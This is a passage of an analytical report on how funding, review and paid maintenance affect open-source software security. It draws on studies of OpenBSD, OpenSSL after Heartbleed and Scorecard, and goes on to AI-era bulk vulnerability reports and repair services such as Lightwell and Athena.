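The grant made B safer, but both numbers that outsiders can see got worse. Nobody can observe the number that matters most to users, because it includes undiscovered flaws. Researchers have tried several ways around this problem, mostly on ordinary software such as operating systems and web browsers. Their results conflict, partly because they counted different things.

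### Popularity, code size and search effort

A popular project attracts donations and volunteers, but also researchers and attackers who look for flaws. Well-funded projects may therefore have more published flaws than poorly funded ones, even if the money prevented some. Popularity is a confounder because it affects both funding and the number of published flaws, which creates a misleading link between them.

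Code size can mislead in the same way. A large program has more places for mistakes and is more likely to have paid staff. Researchers often divide the number of flaws by the number of lines, but this does not correct for how hard people searched. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, did this calculation for the open-source operating system OpenBSD. Code that was new or changed in version 2.4 had 33 reported flaws per million lines, compared with 8.6 for the older code. Version 2.4 added the encryption library OpenSSL and a program for managing encryption keys. They suggest that people looking for flaws may have paid particular attention to this security code.

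Few projects record how much effort goes into finding vulnerabilities. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked for signs of this effort in 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat, another Apache server. If flaws get harder to find as developers remove them, fixes should become rarer. But in Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes could therefore mean that fewer flaws remained or that fewer people were working on fixing them. The data do not show whether the number of people or the number of fixes changed first, since a batch of new reports also brings in more people to fix the flaws.

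Security specialists have long argued about this. Christey (2006), in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, held that a long history of bugs does not show that a product is less secure than others today. He preferred to ask how extensively it had been audited, by whom, and how complex the remaining flaws were. Cowan (2006), in *Re*, replied that past performance is often one of the best predictors available, and that security changes only when something else does, such as a new maintainer taking over. A grant that pays for a new maintainer is such a change, so even on Cowan's view it makes a project's old record a less useful predictor.

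### Tests of Linus's law

Linus's law, Raymond's claim that enough reviewers will find almost any bug, implies that code with more reviewers should be safer. Meneely and Williams (2009) tested this on the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. Meneely's *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* extended the work to the programming language PHP and the network analyser Wireshark. For each source file, he counted the developers who had changed it in the 16 to 24 months before a release, then checked whether it needed a security fix afterwards.

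In the kernel, 284 of 10,454 files turned out to be vulnerable. An average of 5.0 developers had changed each of these, compared with 2.2 for the other files. More developers had also changed the vulnerable files in PHP (6 against 1) and Wireshark (6 against 3). Files changed by six or more developers were more likely to have a vulnerability.

Meneely counted developers before the release and flaws after it, so the people who repaired the flaws could not have inflated the developer count. But developers had also changed the vulnerable kernel files 14.2 times on average, compared with 4.0 times for the rest. Each change can introduce a mistake, and researchers may also examine frequently changed files more closely. The vulnerable files may have had more developers because the work on them was difficult.

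Meneely also mapped which developers had worked on the same files. Files were more likely to be vulnerable when otherwise separate groups of developers had worked on them. This suggests that poor coordination may matter more than the number of developers, and that groups working on the same file should share more of their work.

These studies counted people who wrote code, but Raymond also meant people who read and test it. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) came closer to testing his claim by examining 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size, but files with experienced reviewers were less likely to be.

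The result for the number of reviewers is weak evidence against the law, because developers probably ask more people to review changes that worry them, and those changes may be more likely to contain vulnerabilities in the first place. The result for experience is more useful to a funder, because it suggests paying a few people who know what vulnerabilities look like instead of trying to attract many reviewers.

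### Old code in OpenBSD and Firefox

Ozment and Schechter avoided some of the confounding by following one body of code over time. They started with OpenBSD 2.3, released in May 1998, and traced each flaw reported over the next 7.5 years to the version that introduced it. Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already in the code when version 2.3 came out.

People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Based on a statistical model of the decline, people had found an estimated 67.6% of the old flaws by the end of the period, leaving about 42. The expected wait for the next report had grown from about 20 days to 42. Progress was slow, since half of the reported old flaws went unreported for at least 2.6 years.

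Rescorla had been unable to rule out a constant rate of discovery in the systems he studied. Differences in measurement probably explain part of his disagreement with Ozment and Schechter. His database often left out older affected versions, so flaws could appear newer than they were, while Ozment and Schechter dated each flaw from the code. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first, so their result shows that patient maintenance can reduce the number of remaining flaws but doesn't establish that it usually does.

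The researchers could not measure how many people had searched for flaws, for how long or with what skill. If half the searchers had lost interest, reports would have halved even with the remaining flaws just as easy to find. The counts may also understate the improvement, because OpenBSD's developers added protections that make some flaws harder to exploit without removing them.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 vulnerabilities from nine years of Firefox. They concluded that both programs had become more secure, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones did. The improvement seems to come more from fixing old mistakes than from making fewer new ones.

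Firefox had almost ten times as many vulnerabilities per line as OpenBSD, and Shi and colleagues took this to mean it was less secure. But Firefox's vulnerabilities also had shorter lifetimes on average, which the researchers thought might be due to a larger developer community, test releases and a mature bug-tracking system. Searching more heavily for vulnerabilities would both uncover more of them and shorten their lifetimes, so the difference in density may partly reflect better detection.

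### OpenSSL after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is the clearest case of a neglected project that suddenly received money. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library that let attackers steal private keys and passwords from servers. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that an estimated 24 to 55% of popular websites using encryption were exposed. The project had no full-time developers, about $2,000 a year in donations and almost 1,500 unresolved issues.

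The Linux Foundation responded by setting up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which paid for two full-time developers and an audit. Other donations paid for two more developers. The enlarged team wrote a security policy, required a core member to approve every change, and deleted old code, including support for an insecure protocol. The library shrank by about 11% when the main clean-up began in February 2015. Monthly changes more than tripled, and the number of unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, eventually rose from 42 to 152.

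| Period | Flaws reported | Flaws per year | Average severity, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Heartbleed | 64 | 4.0 | 5.63 |
| 2014–2016 | 91 | 30.3 | 5.25 |
| 2017–2019 | 22 | 7.3 | 4.18 |

The number of published flaws in OpenSSL rose sharply while its staff were cleaning up the code, but only five of the 91 flaws from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. The other 86 were older, and finding them made the library safer.

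The later figure is just as easy to misread. In the four years before Heartbleed, people reported seven flaws a year, almost the same as in 2017 to 2019. But hardly anyone was looking for flaws in the earlier period, so a similar count is a much better result after OpenSSL had added developers, routine fuzzing and regular code scans. The flaws also became less severe, which points to an improvement, though severity scores do not capture everything that matters to users.

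Heartbleed brought publicity, volunteers and money all at once, and Walden's study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much four salaries would have achieved without the scandal. In the 68 months after Heartbleed, 554 people contributed changes, 331 of them only once. Google and the OpenBSD project started their own versions of OpenSSL in 2014, called BoringSSL and LibreSSL. Tracing the same inherited flaws through all three would show which team removed them fastest, although all three teams were putting in new effort.

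Some of OpenSSL's gains came from having less code to maintain. Removing code costs little and may become more common. Linux networking developers are considering removing old drivers to stop a stream of AI-generated bug reports about them, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*.

### Scorecard practices and known flaws

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared OpenSSF Scorecard ratings, which run from 0 to 10, with the number of flaws reported in 2,422 packages from PyPI and npm, the main public index of JavaScript software. Surprisingly, packages with higher ratings had more reported flaws, about half a flaw more for each extra point. The link was weak, since the ratings explained only 4% of the variation in the number of flaws.

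Zahan and colleagues did not adjust for popularity, and the average package in their data had 72 million downloads a year. They also included only packages with at least one known flaw. This excluded well-made packages with no known flaws and neglected packages that nobody had examined, which could have biased the result in either direction.

*Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), a larger study of 146,951 npm packages, found the opposite. Higher scores were associated with fewer known flaws still open. The study adjusted for the packages' age, size, downloads, contributors and number of dependencies, and also matched projects that scored above the median with similar projects that scored below it.

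Both results could be correct, because the studies differed in what they measured as well as in their samples. The 2022 study counted every flaw that outsiders had reported in a package, including those its developers had fixed. The 2025 study counted only unfixed flaws, but included those in a project's dependencies. If outsiders report ten flaws in a package and its developers fix them all, the 2022 measure rises by ten and the 2025 measure does not change.

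The size of the newer effect is uncertain. Zahan and Williams interpret a coefficient of −1.4 as 1.4 fewer flaws for each point of Scorecard score, but their model predicts the logarithm of the expected number of flaws, so the coefficient multiplies that number by e^(−1.4), or about 0.25. That would be a 75% reduction for a single point, which seems implausibly large. One of Scorecard's checks also lowers a project's score if it has open vulnerabilities, so some of the link between scores and vulnerabilities is automatic unless the researchers removed that check from the overall score.

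Projects that declared a licence also had fewer open flaws, which suggests that the matching did not remove all the confounding. A licence file does nothing to secure code, so it probably reflects careful maintainers, and other practices on the list may partly reflect that care too. Code review was associated with more open flaws even after matching, as in Chromium.

The results for update speed were also mixed. After matching, projects with higher scores took about 75 days longer to replace vulnerable dependencies, where the average was 1,085 days. High scores were associated with faster updates in large, new projects with many contributors, but with slower updates in small, old ones. Zahan and Williams suggest that the practices create extra work for small teams. A funder might therefore pay for someone to work on a small project before asking it to adopt more practices.

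Comparing projects at a single moment can also confuse cause and effect, because the discovery of flaws can lead a project to improve its practices. OpenSSL earned a badge for good development practices in February 2016. Anyone who surveyed projects that year would have recorded that it had excellent practices and dozens of recent flaws.

### What funding programmes have achieved

Funders usually publish what they spent and what their grantees did. Alpha-Omega, which Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft fund, invested $5.8 million in 14 projects in 2025 and completed more than 60 audits and other engagements, according to OpenSSF.

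| Programme | Money or staff | Work and practices | Flaws found or fixed | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF in 2025 | $5.8 million from Alpha-Omega | Audits, threat models, five fuzzing frameworks | 52 fixed | None reported |
| GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund | $10,000 per project | Training and security check-ins | 191 new CVEs | None in GitHub's totals |
| OSS-Fuzz on OpenSSL | Free to the project | Continuous fuzz tests | Nine credited to it | None in Walden's study |
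| Paid maintenance of OpenSSL | Four full-time developers | Review rules, tests, release policy | 91 fixed in 2014–2016 | None in Walden's study |

Dividing $5.8 million by 52 fixes does not give a meaningful cost per flaw. The fixes come from focused security work across OpenSSF, whose *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists them alongside six new threat models (analyses of how someone might attack a program). Alpha-Omega's money also pays for people and systems whose effects appear later, if at all. In 2024 it helped to staff security teams at ten organisations, including the Python Software Foundation.

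Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025) gives examples of this work. The Apache Software Foundation was testing a more trustworthy way to publish releases, the Eclipse Foundation repaired a flaw in its index of editor extensions, and Node.js fixed critical vulnerabilities. These are improvements to software that millions of people use. However, the report only describes activity, some of which would probably have happened without the grants.

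Even the amount spent can be uncertain. Alpha-Omega reports nearly $4.5 million in grants for 2024, while OpenSSF, describing the same work, reports nearly $6 million. The two figures may cover different dates or different payments. A study of what the money achieved would first have to establish how much was spent.

The funders are more confident. In the Linux Foundation's announcement of the March 2026 grants, one supporter says that four years of work with Alpha-Omega have "proven it can deliver real results". His example is helping the Rust Foundation adopt a safer way of publishing packages. This is evidence that a practice spread, which is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that there were fewer break-ins.

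The results of fuzzing are easier to verify. Walden found that the discovery technique was named for only 16 of OpenSSL's 177 known vulnerabilities (9%). It was fuzzing in all 16 cases, and nine mentioned OSS-Fuzz specifically. Fuzzing's true share is unknown because the technique was not named for the other flaws, and people who use a fuzzer may be more likely to mention their method. A better test could compare code that the fuzzer reaches with similar code that it does not, and check where other people later find flaws.

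OpenSSL's history provides detailed evidence on paid maintenance, but from only one project. Surveys could cover many more projects, but they rely on what maintainers report. If paid maintainers report better security practices than unpaid ones, the pay may have given them time for security work. It may also have gone to people who already followed those practices, or made recipients want to show that the money was well spent. Project records can resolve some of this uncertainty, for example by showing whether review became more common after the first payment.

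The table does not show how many users installed the fixes. Walden cites a study which found that the 100 most popular websites had repaired Heartbleed within 48 hours, while less popular sites took longer.

### Fixes that nobody announced

Paying people to write fixes may also not address the part of the process that causes the delay. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,951 CVEs with a record of earlier work on GitHub. For 3,228 of them (15.4%), at least a year passed between the first trace of the flaw on GitHub and its publication in the US National Vulnerability Database.

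The researchers studied a sample of 94 of these slow cases by hand. The median time to write a patch was nine days, but the median time to public disclosure was 619 days. Most of the measurable delay therefore came after developers had written the patch. In six cases, nobody reported the flaw as a vulnerability until after the patch was released.

The fixes were released long before the vulnerabilities were announced, so a user who installed every update would already have been safe. But a company that updated only when its scanner found a matching CVE could have stayed exposed for more than a year, while anyone who studied the public patch could have worked out the flaw. Common causes of the delay included late reports to the database, misjudged severity and a lack of active maintenance. Paying someone to recognise security fixes and publish advisories might help more with the first two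 than paying another programmer.

The nine-day median needs some caution because it can include only flaws with a known patch, and in 22 of the 94 cases the researchers found a report but no patch. Six other flaws received a patch only after they became public, on average 708 days after the first report. Sridharkumar and colleagues deliberately chose slow cases, so the 619-day figure isn't evidence about the typical flaw.

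Automated tools could help maintainers notice such cases sooner. Existing detectors recognised 1,059 of 2,402 protracted vulnerabilities, or 44%. The researchers' tool, DeeptraVul, which also analyses discussions and proposed changes, raised coverage by 14%. A maintainer would need to know how often it raises false alarms before relying on it.

### What carries over to AI projects

Results from Linux, OpenBSD, OpenSSL and npm packages apply to AI software such as vLLM or LangChain only to the extent that the projects are similar. The OpenBSD result probably transfers least well because it depended on a large body of old code. In the last version studied, 61% of the lines had not changed in 7.5 years. Developers of serving engines and agent frameworks rewrite their code much more often, so they may add flaws as fast as others remove old ones.

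The OpenSSL case is most relevant to small libraries that much AI software depends on, such as Starlette, whose maintainer already had many security reports to handle when BadHost arrived. Paying a few salaries could make a large difference to such libraries. The same money would probably achieve less in a project whose sponsors already employ many engineers to work on it.

Zahan and Williams's findings on large, new projects may apply to popular AI software, but they come from JavaScript packages, and AI developers mostly use Python. None of these studies covers weaknesses in a model's behaviour, and the 25-project audit did not follow its AI projects over time.

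### A staggered funding trial

Funders could measure the effect of funding on AI projects directly by giving every suitable applicant a grant, in random order. Suppose 120 projects qualify, including serving engines, model loaders, agent frameworks and tool connectors, and each receives $50,000 for one year of security work.

| Projects | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 40 | Grant | Grant has ended | Grant has ended |
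| Second 40 | Waiting | Grant | Grant has ended |
| Last 40 | Waiting | Waiting | Grant |

At the end of the first year, comparing the first 40 projects with the 80 still waiting shows what difference the money made. Checking the first 40 again a year later shows whether any improvement lasted after the payments stopped. Projects have a reason to take part because they all eventually get the grant, and the random order prevents funders from giving it first to those already doing well.

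The trial also has to hold search effort constant. An independent team would spend 40 hours searching each project for flaws at the start, after one year and again after two, using the same methods for all projects in each round. AI tools will improve between rounds, but equally for funded and waiting projects. The team would report every flaw privately and record how long the project took to repair it. Outside researchers could still report flaws, since the main result would not depend on how many they reported.

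If the search finds an average of ten serious flaws per waiting project, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much projects differ) of six, the trial would have about a 73% chance of detecting a fall to seven after the first year, but only a 41% chance of detecting a fall to eight. Adjusting for each project's result at the start and including the second year would improve these odds. The grants would cost $6 million, and the three rounds of searching would take 14,400 hours, or about $2.2 million at $150 an hour. The total of about $8.2 million is less than the $12.5 million granted in March 2026.

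To measure exposure, the researchers would also need to know which versions people run. They could estimate this roughly from download records, and more accurately if volunteer operators, such as hospitals and universities, reported when they installed each fix. If funded projects repaired flaws faster but operators updated no sooner, the next grants should go towards making updates easier.

Shared code would make the grant appear less effective than it is, because when a funded project repairs a library that a waiting project also uses, both become safer. The organisers could reduce this effect by putting closely related projects in the same group. The waiting projects would also get free reports from the repeated searches, so the trial would measure what the grant adds to regular outside review. GitHub could run a smaller version of the trial by admitting equally qualified applicants to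 its fund in random order.

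## Open-source projects and company security teams compared

A company that depends on open-source software can give money to the project, have its own security staff work on the code, or subscribe to a service that repairs it. These options overlap. Google pays the team that secures Chrome, a browser built on open-source code, and Red Hat's engineers contribute fixes to projects that Red Hat also sells. The table compares the usual position of a project's maintainers with that of a company's security team.

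| | Open-source maintainers | Company security team |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Grants, donations and employers' time | The company's budget or its customers' subscriptions |
| Staff | Volunteers and people whose employers let them contribute | Employees whom managers can assign |
| Private systems | Usually no access | Access to private code, settings and logs |
| Speed of repair | Depends on who is free to write and review a fix | Depends on the company's other priorities |
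| Coverage | The project's own code, often only recent versions | The software that the company or its customers run |
| Who receives the fix | Everyone | The company, its customers, or everyone if it sends the fix upstream |

In July 2026, the developers of curl began a month-long break from taking security reports because they were burnt out, according to the podcast Open Source Security (2026). A company with a large security team, by contrast, can usually find someone to cover for a colleague who needs a rest.

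### A $12.5 million grant and a $5 billion commitment

In March 2026, AI companies and cloud providers granted $12.5 million for open-source security. Two months later, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced a $5 billion commitment to Lightwell, their repair service for business customers. The commitment is 400 times as large as the grants, but the two figures measure different things.

The donors gave $12.5 million, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage, according to Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation secures $12.5 million to strengthen open source security*. IBM and Red Hat plan to spend their $5 billion on a business of their own. Red Hat sells the service by subscription, so the two companies may eventually recover the whole cost and make a profit.

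Red Hat says that more than 20,000 engineers will work on the project, but not over how many years the companies will spend the $5 billion, or on what. The $5 billion comes to at most $250,000 per engineer, which might pay for little more than a year of full-time work. The money may therefore run out quickly, many engineers may work on Lightwell only part-time, or the companies may pay their salaries from another budget.

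Some of the work predates Lightwell, because IBM already used more than 62,000 open-source packages and had to keep them secure for its own products. The Stack's *Red Hat's $5 billion answer to Mythos* describes Lightwell as what Red Hat has always done, securing its customers first and improving the wider ecosystem over time.

At $250,000 a year each, the $12.5 million would pay for 50 engineers for one year. Michael Winser, a co-founder of Alpha-Omega, wants to bring AI security help to hundreds of thousands of projects. Split among even 100,000 projects, the grants would come to $125 each, so most of the money has to go into tools and staff that many projects share. When the grants were announced, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer, said that money alone would not solve the problem AI tools are causing for security teams.

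Comparing results would be fairer than comparing budgets. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Red Hat says Lightwell has repaired more than 400 previously unknown flaws in basic Java libraries since its launch. To compare that with a grant programme, outsiders would need to know how much of the $5 billion IBM and Red Hat had spent by then, how serious the flaws were, and how many of the fixes the libraries' maintainers had accepted.

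### How long repairs take

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, measured repair times in a decade of public records. One source was a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives software vendors 120 days to repair a flaw. For the flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, which suggests that many vendors work to the deadline. The median rose to 148 days in the most recent quarter, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 flaws.

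Chrome's developers were faster, with a median time to fix flaws reported by outsiders of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. For reports that credited an AI system, the median was 16 to 26 days. These reports may include better evidence or describe flaws that are easier to fix. The short history of AI reports may also lower the median, because a flaw reported in September can count as fixed by November only if the repair was quick.

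These figures do not show whether companies or communities repair flaws faster. Chrome has paid staff and mostly open code, so it belongs partly to both groups. Liu, Hu and colleagues measured their 25-day median for Python packages from public disclosure, while the Chrome and Zero Day Initiative medians are measured from the private report.

Differences in severity can also distort the comparison. Suppose a company and a volunteer project both repair critical flaws in 10 days and minor ones in 90. If 80% of the company's reports concern critical flaws but only 20% of the project's do, the company's average will be 26 days and the project's 74. The published medians for Chrome and the Zero Day Initiative combine flaws of all severities, so readers can't use them to rule out this effect.

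### Why most bulk reports remain unfixed

The time to fix a flaw can be measured only for flaws that are fixed. Lbath and colleagues therefore also compared several programmes, some of which predate today's AI tools, by the share of reports that led to a fix.

| Programme | How it reports flaws | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, 2021 | Automated tests that projects have built into their work | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
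| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected reports from Google's specialists | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, October 2026 | Selected reports from Google's AI agent | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, February 2026 | Selected reports from an AI system | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, 2019–2023 | Automated reports to Linux kernel developers | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet, November 2026 | Bulk reports, with help from paid researchers | 2,118 | 24% |
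| Anthropic, November 2026 | Bulk reports that an outside firm had reviewed | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Bulk reports sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW, June 2025 | Bulk reports through the bug bounty site HackerOne | 1,060 | 12% |

Developers fixed 58% to 94% of the flaws in the first four rows, but only 5% to 26% of flaws reported in bulk. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of the reports, so the method of reporting may not explain the whole gap.

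OSS-Fuzz and syzbot both have figures for repairs made within 90 days, which partly correct for age because older reports get no credit for having had more time. The gap between the two fuzzers is still 45 percentage points. Both send their reports to open-source developers, and both sets of figures predate the recent surge in AI reports. Projects that use OSS-Fuzz have agreed to the tests and often helped to write them, which may make their developers more willing to act on the results. These projects may also have been better organised to begin with.

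Invalid reports explain little of the low fix rate for Anthropic's reviewed findings. Independent firms had earlier checked 1,752 findings from Anthropic's Mythos Preview model and confirmed 90.6% of them. If the same share of the 1,871 reviewed reports were valid, developers would have fixed 27% of the real flaws, compared with 25% of all the reports. Even if half of the reports that Anthropic sent directly were wrong, the share fixed would rise only from 5% to 10%. Lack of time may explain more, since projects had fixed 12% of Anthropic's reports across both groups by November, about twice the share in June.

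Companies with salaried security teams can also be slow to fix flaws when an outsider reports many at once. XBOW, which makes an AI agent for finding flaws, sent 1,060 reports to bug bounty programmes, which are mostly run by companies. The programmes had closed 886 of the reports and judged 72% of those, about 640, to be genuine. Only 130 had been fixed, about a fifth of the genuine reports. Some of the reports were recent when XBOW published the figures, but the same is true of many reports to volunteers.

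People who report a flaw can make a fix more likely by including a patch. Maintainers merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI funds to help open-source projects, though they had fixed only 24% of the flaws it reported. The researchers may have written patches mainly for the clearest cases, but a maintainer can review a good patch faster than write one.

Teams that search their own code have an advantage because the people who find a flaw can also get it fixed. Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft all released many times more fixes after scanning their own code with AI. In the first ten months of 2026, vendors and projects also published 2.8 times as many CVE records about their own software as a year earlier, while third parties such as bug bounty programmes published 1.6 times as many. Lbath and colleagues conclude that the owners of code have so far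 gained the most from AI. Open-source projects also own their code, which is a reason to give their maintainers the tools and the time to use them.

### What AI companies let outsiders report

Most company repair times cover only flaws that the company accepted. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied AI companies' rules for flaw reports. They took 264 vendors from product lists by the research firm Gartner, merged duplicate entries and searched for each vendor's policy on its website, on bug bounty sites and through search engines.

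| How outsiders can report a flaw | Share of 264 vendors |
|---|---|
| A programme that pays rewards | 40% |
| A disclosure programme without rewards | 16% |
| Only an email address or similar contact | 8% |
| No channel found | 36% |

The researchers sorted the 168 documents they found into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. The researchers split the relevant text from these vendors' policies into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages, and their agreement scored 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One of them then labelled the rest.

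| Type of problem | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model by questioning it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by a model | 1 | 6 |

The vendors mostly accept reports of ordinary security failures, such as one customer reading another's data. They often exclude unwanted behaviour by the model itself. Google explains that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. OpenAI says that problems with a model are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. These are reasonable grounds for not paying a bounty, but a researcher still needs somewhere to report a jailbreak that works inside an agent with access to customer records. Eight vendors, including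 OpenAI, offer a separate reporting channel without a reward. Anthropic has expanded its bounty programme to cover ways around its models' safeguards.

A policy that does not mention AI may still cover AI flaws. The code editor Cursor has no AI terms in its policy, but its developers fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Piao and colleagues also could not see private bounty programmes or internal testing, so their counts show what outsiders can expect when they report a problem, which is only part of a security team's work.

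On this measure, the companies compare well with open-source projects. Korczynski and Korczynski found a security policy in nine of 25 AI projects, or 36%, while 56% of the AI vendors had at least a disclosure programme. However, with a sample of only 25, the true share of projects could be anywhere from about 18% to 57%. The groups also overlap, because the vendors include Hugging Face and Mozilla, which both publish open-source software. The differences between types of company are larger than the difference between companies and projects. Only 8% of model providers had no disclosure channel, compared with 68% of vendors of data-science and machine-learning platforms.

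### How Lightwell works

Suppose a bank runs version 3 of a Java library whose maintainers now support only version 5. The maintainers fix a flaw in version 5 and tell users to upgrade, but upgrading would break the bank's payment system. The bank needs a backport, which is the same fix rewritten for version 3. Few volunteers want to write one, because it helps only users who have put off upgrading.

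Lightwell sells this work in two forms. Lightwell Network gives subscribers a catalogue of packages that Red Hat has already repaired. It held more than 6,500 at the launch in July, according to IBM (2026). Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier takes requests. Máirín Duffy, an engineer at Red Hat, described the steps to Infosecurity Magazine:

1. The bank reports a flaw in the exact version it runs.
2. Red Hat checks whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether it affects that version.
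3. Its engineers write a backport.
4. They work with the upstream project to make sure that the fix is technically acceptable.
5. Red Hat builds the package on its own machines and signs it.
6. The bank installs the package.

Customers of the premium service need to have reports and access to an AI model that can find such flaws, so the service is little use to a company without security staff. Red Hat first offered it only to financial firms and plans to add government, healthcare and telecommunications.

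Duffy told Open Source Security that Red Hat sends its fixes upstream so that nobody has to maintain a private version alone. She also said that Lightwell should help less exciting libraries that companies rely on. Researchers tend to scan well-known projects such as Linux and curl, partly because finding a flaw in one can make them famous. Like Akrites, Lightwell will probably prioritize the neglected libraries that its paying members need.

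### How Athena works

Chainguard, a company that sells secured versions of open-source packages, launched Athena on 15 June 2026. Two banks, BNY and JPMorganChase, had told Chainguard that AI models were finding flaws in open-source packages faster than their staff could fix them. Athena lets such companies pool what they find.

In *Security and Vendor response*, Saini says that a coalition member submits a flaw through an encrypted portal and chooses who may see it and how long it stays secret. Chainguard removes duplicates, works out when the flaw entered the code and checks whether the newest version already contains a fix. It then repairs the package privately and gives members the repaired build. Members that run networks or security products can block attacks on the flaw before a clean fix exists. Afterwards, the coalition coordinates disclosure to the upstream project.

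Chainguard reported more than 20,000 findings and over 2,000 patches in 500 projects at the launch. Three weeks later, it said it had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities. These are the company's own figures, and the processed vulnerabilities have not necessarily been repaired. Chainguard does not say how many of the patches the upstream projects accepted.

Some banks have chosen an arrangement with more open governance, the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA), which a Linux Foundation group for the financial industry set up in June. It lets them pay for each fix once and share it. In a pilot, OSERA's engineers backported fixes to four important Java frameworks, and members received the fixes first through a private repository. Where the upstream project cannot take a fix, OSERA maintains a public fork. Vendors under contract support each backport for 12 or 24 months,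 so a bank knows how long it has to upgrade.

### Patches that paying members receive first

In a conventional embargo, customers normally receive nothing until the agreed date. Athena instead gives members a repaired build before the flaw is public. Lightwell's premium customers can also request fixes under embargo.

The companies argue that the most important systems should get a fix before it is published and attackers can study it. Subscriptions also pay for repairs that volunteers have no time to write. If the fixes then go upstream, users who pay nothing benefit from work that banks funded. The objection is that everyone else keeps running the vulnerable version even though a fix exists.

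Whether those users gain or lose depends on when they would otherwise have received the fix. Suppose a university and a bank use the same library. The service can write a fix in ten days and gives members a 30-day head start.

| Case | Bank receives the fix | University receives the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Service publishes the fix at once | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| Service gives members a head start | Day 10 | Day 40 |
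| No service, and maintainers need 90 days | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| No service, and maintainers need 20 days | Day 20 | Day 20 |

With the service, the university gets the fix 50 days sooner if the maintainers are overloaded, but 20 days later if they would have fixed the flaw alone in 20 days. The low share of bulk reports that lead to fixes suggests that the first case is common, at least for flaws that AI finds in large numbers.

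The members' head start also puts other users at risk. Once a member installs the repaired build on its working systems, an attacker who obtains a copy can compare it with the vulnerable version, as he could with a public patch, and develop a working attack on every user who is not a member. This risk grows with the number of members.

A seller also has a reason to lengthen the head start, since early access is part of what customers pay for. Red Hat's promise to send every fix upstream limits this incentive. It generally prefers embargoes of less than 45 days, but it respects the wishes of whoever found the flaw. IBM has also offered Lightwell Network free to more than 185 research universities and about 100 large non-profit organisations and think tanks. That helps the university in the example with repairs already in the catalogue, but the offer does not cover the premium service or the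 many small companies that use the same libraries.

Saini proposes two measures of how well the arrangement serves everyone else. One is the time between a member receiving a repaired build and the fix appearing in the public project. The other is the share of findings that lead to an upstream fix. No vendor had published either when Saini wrote. Both should be easy to calculate from the companies' own records, and publishing them would reveal nothing about unrepaired flaws if they covered only completed cases.

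### Tasks that only an internal team can do

Even the best upstream maintainers can't see how a company uses their software. They can document its intended use, but only the company knows that one department has connected a serving engine to the internet or that an agent's account can read payroll records.

The same applies to the company's private code, the instructions it gives a model and the permissions of its agents. A company can hire consultants to examine them, but its own staff must give them access and decide what to change. If someone breaks in, the internal team also has to preserve the logs, replace stolen passwords and decide which systems to shut down. An outsider who does not know which machine processes salaries could do more damage than the attacker by shutting down the wrong one.

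Installing fixes is the most common of these tasks, and companies often do it slowly. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon report in which organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the vulnerabilities in their systems that attackers were known to be exploiting in 2025. An earlier study of companies found that a patch for ordinary desktop software could take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. A bank could therefore pay for early access to a fix and lose the benefit because nobody had tested it with the payment system.

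A company can write a fix for a public library, but only the maintainers can put it in the official release that other users install. The maintainers may also know why the faulty code exists and which other programs a change would break. Both in-house teams and maintainers can search public code for flaws. BNY and JPMorganChase had capable models and still wanted outside help with repairs, which suggests that most projects don't need more searching.

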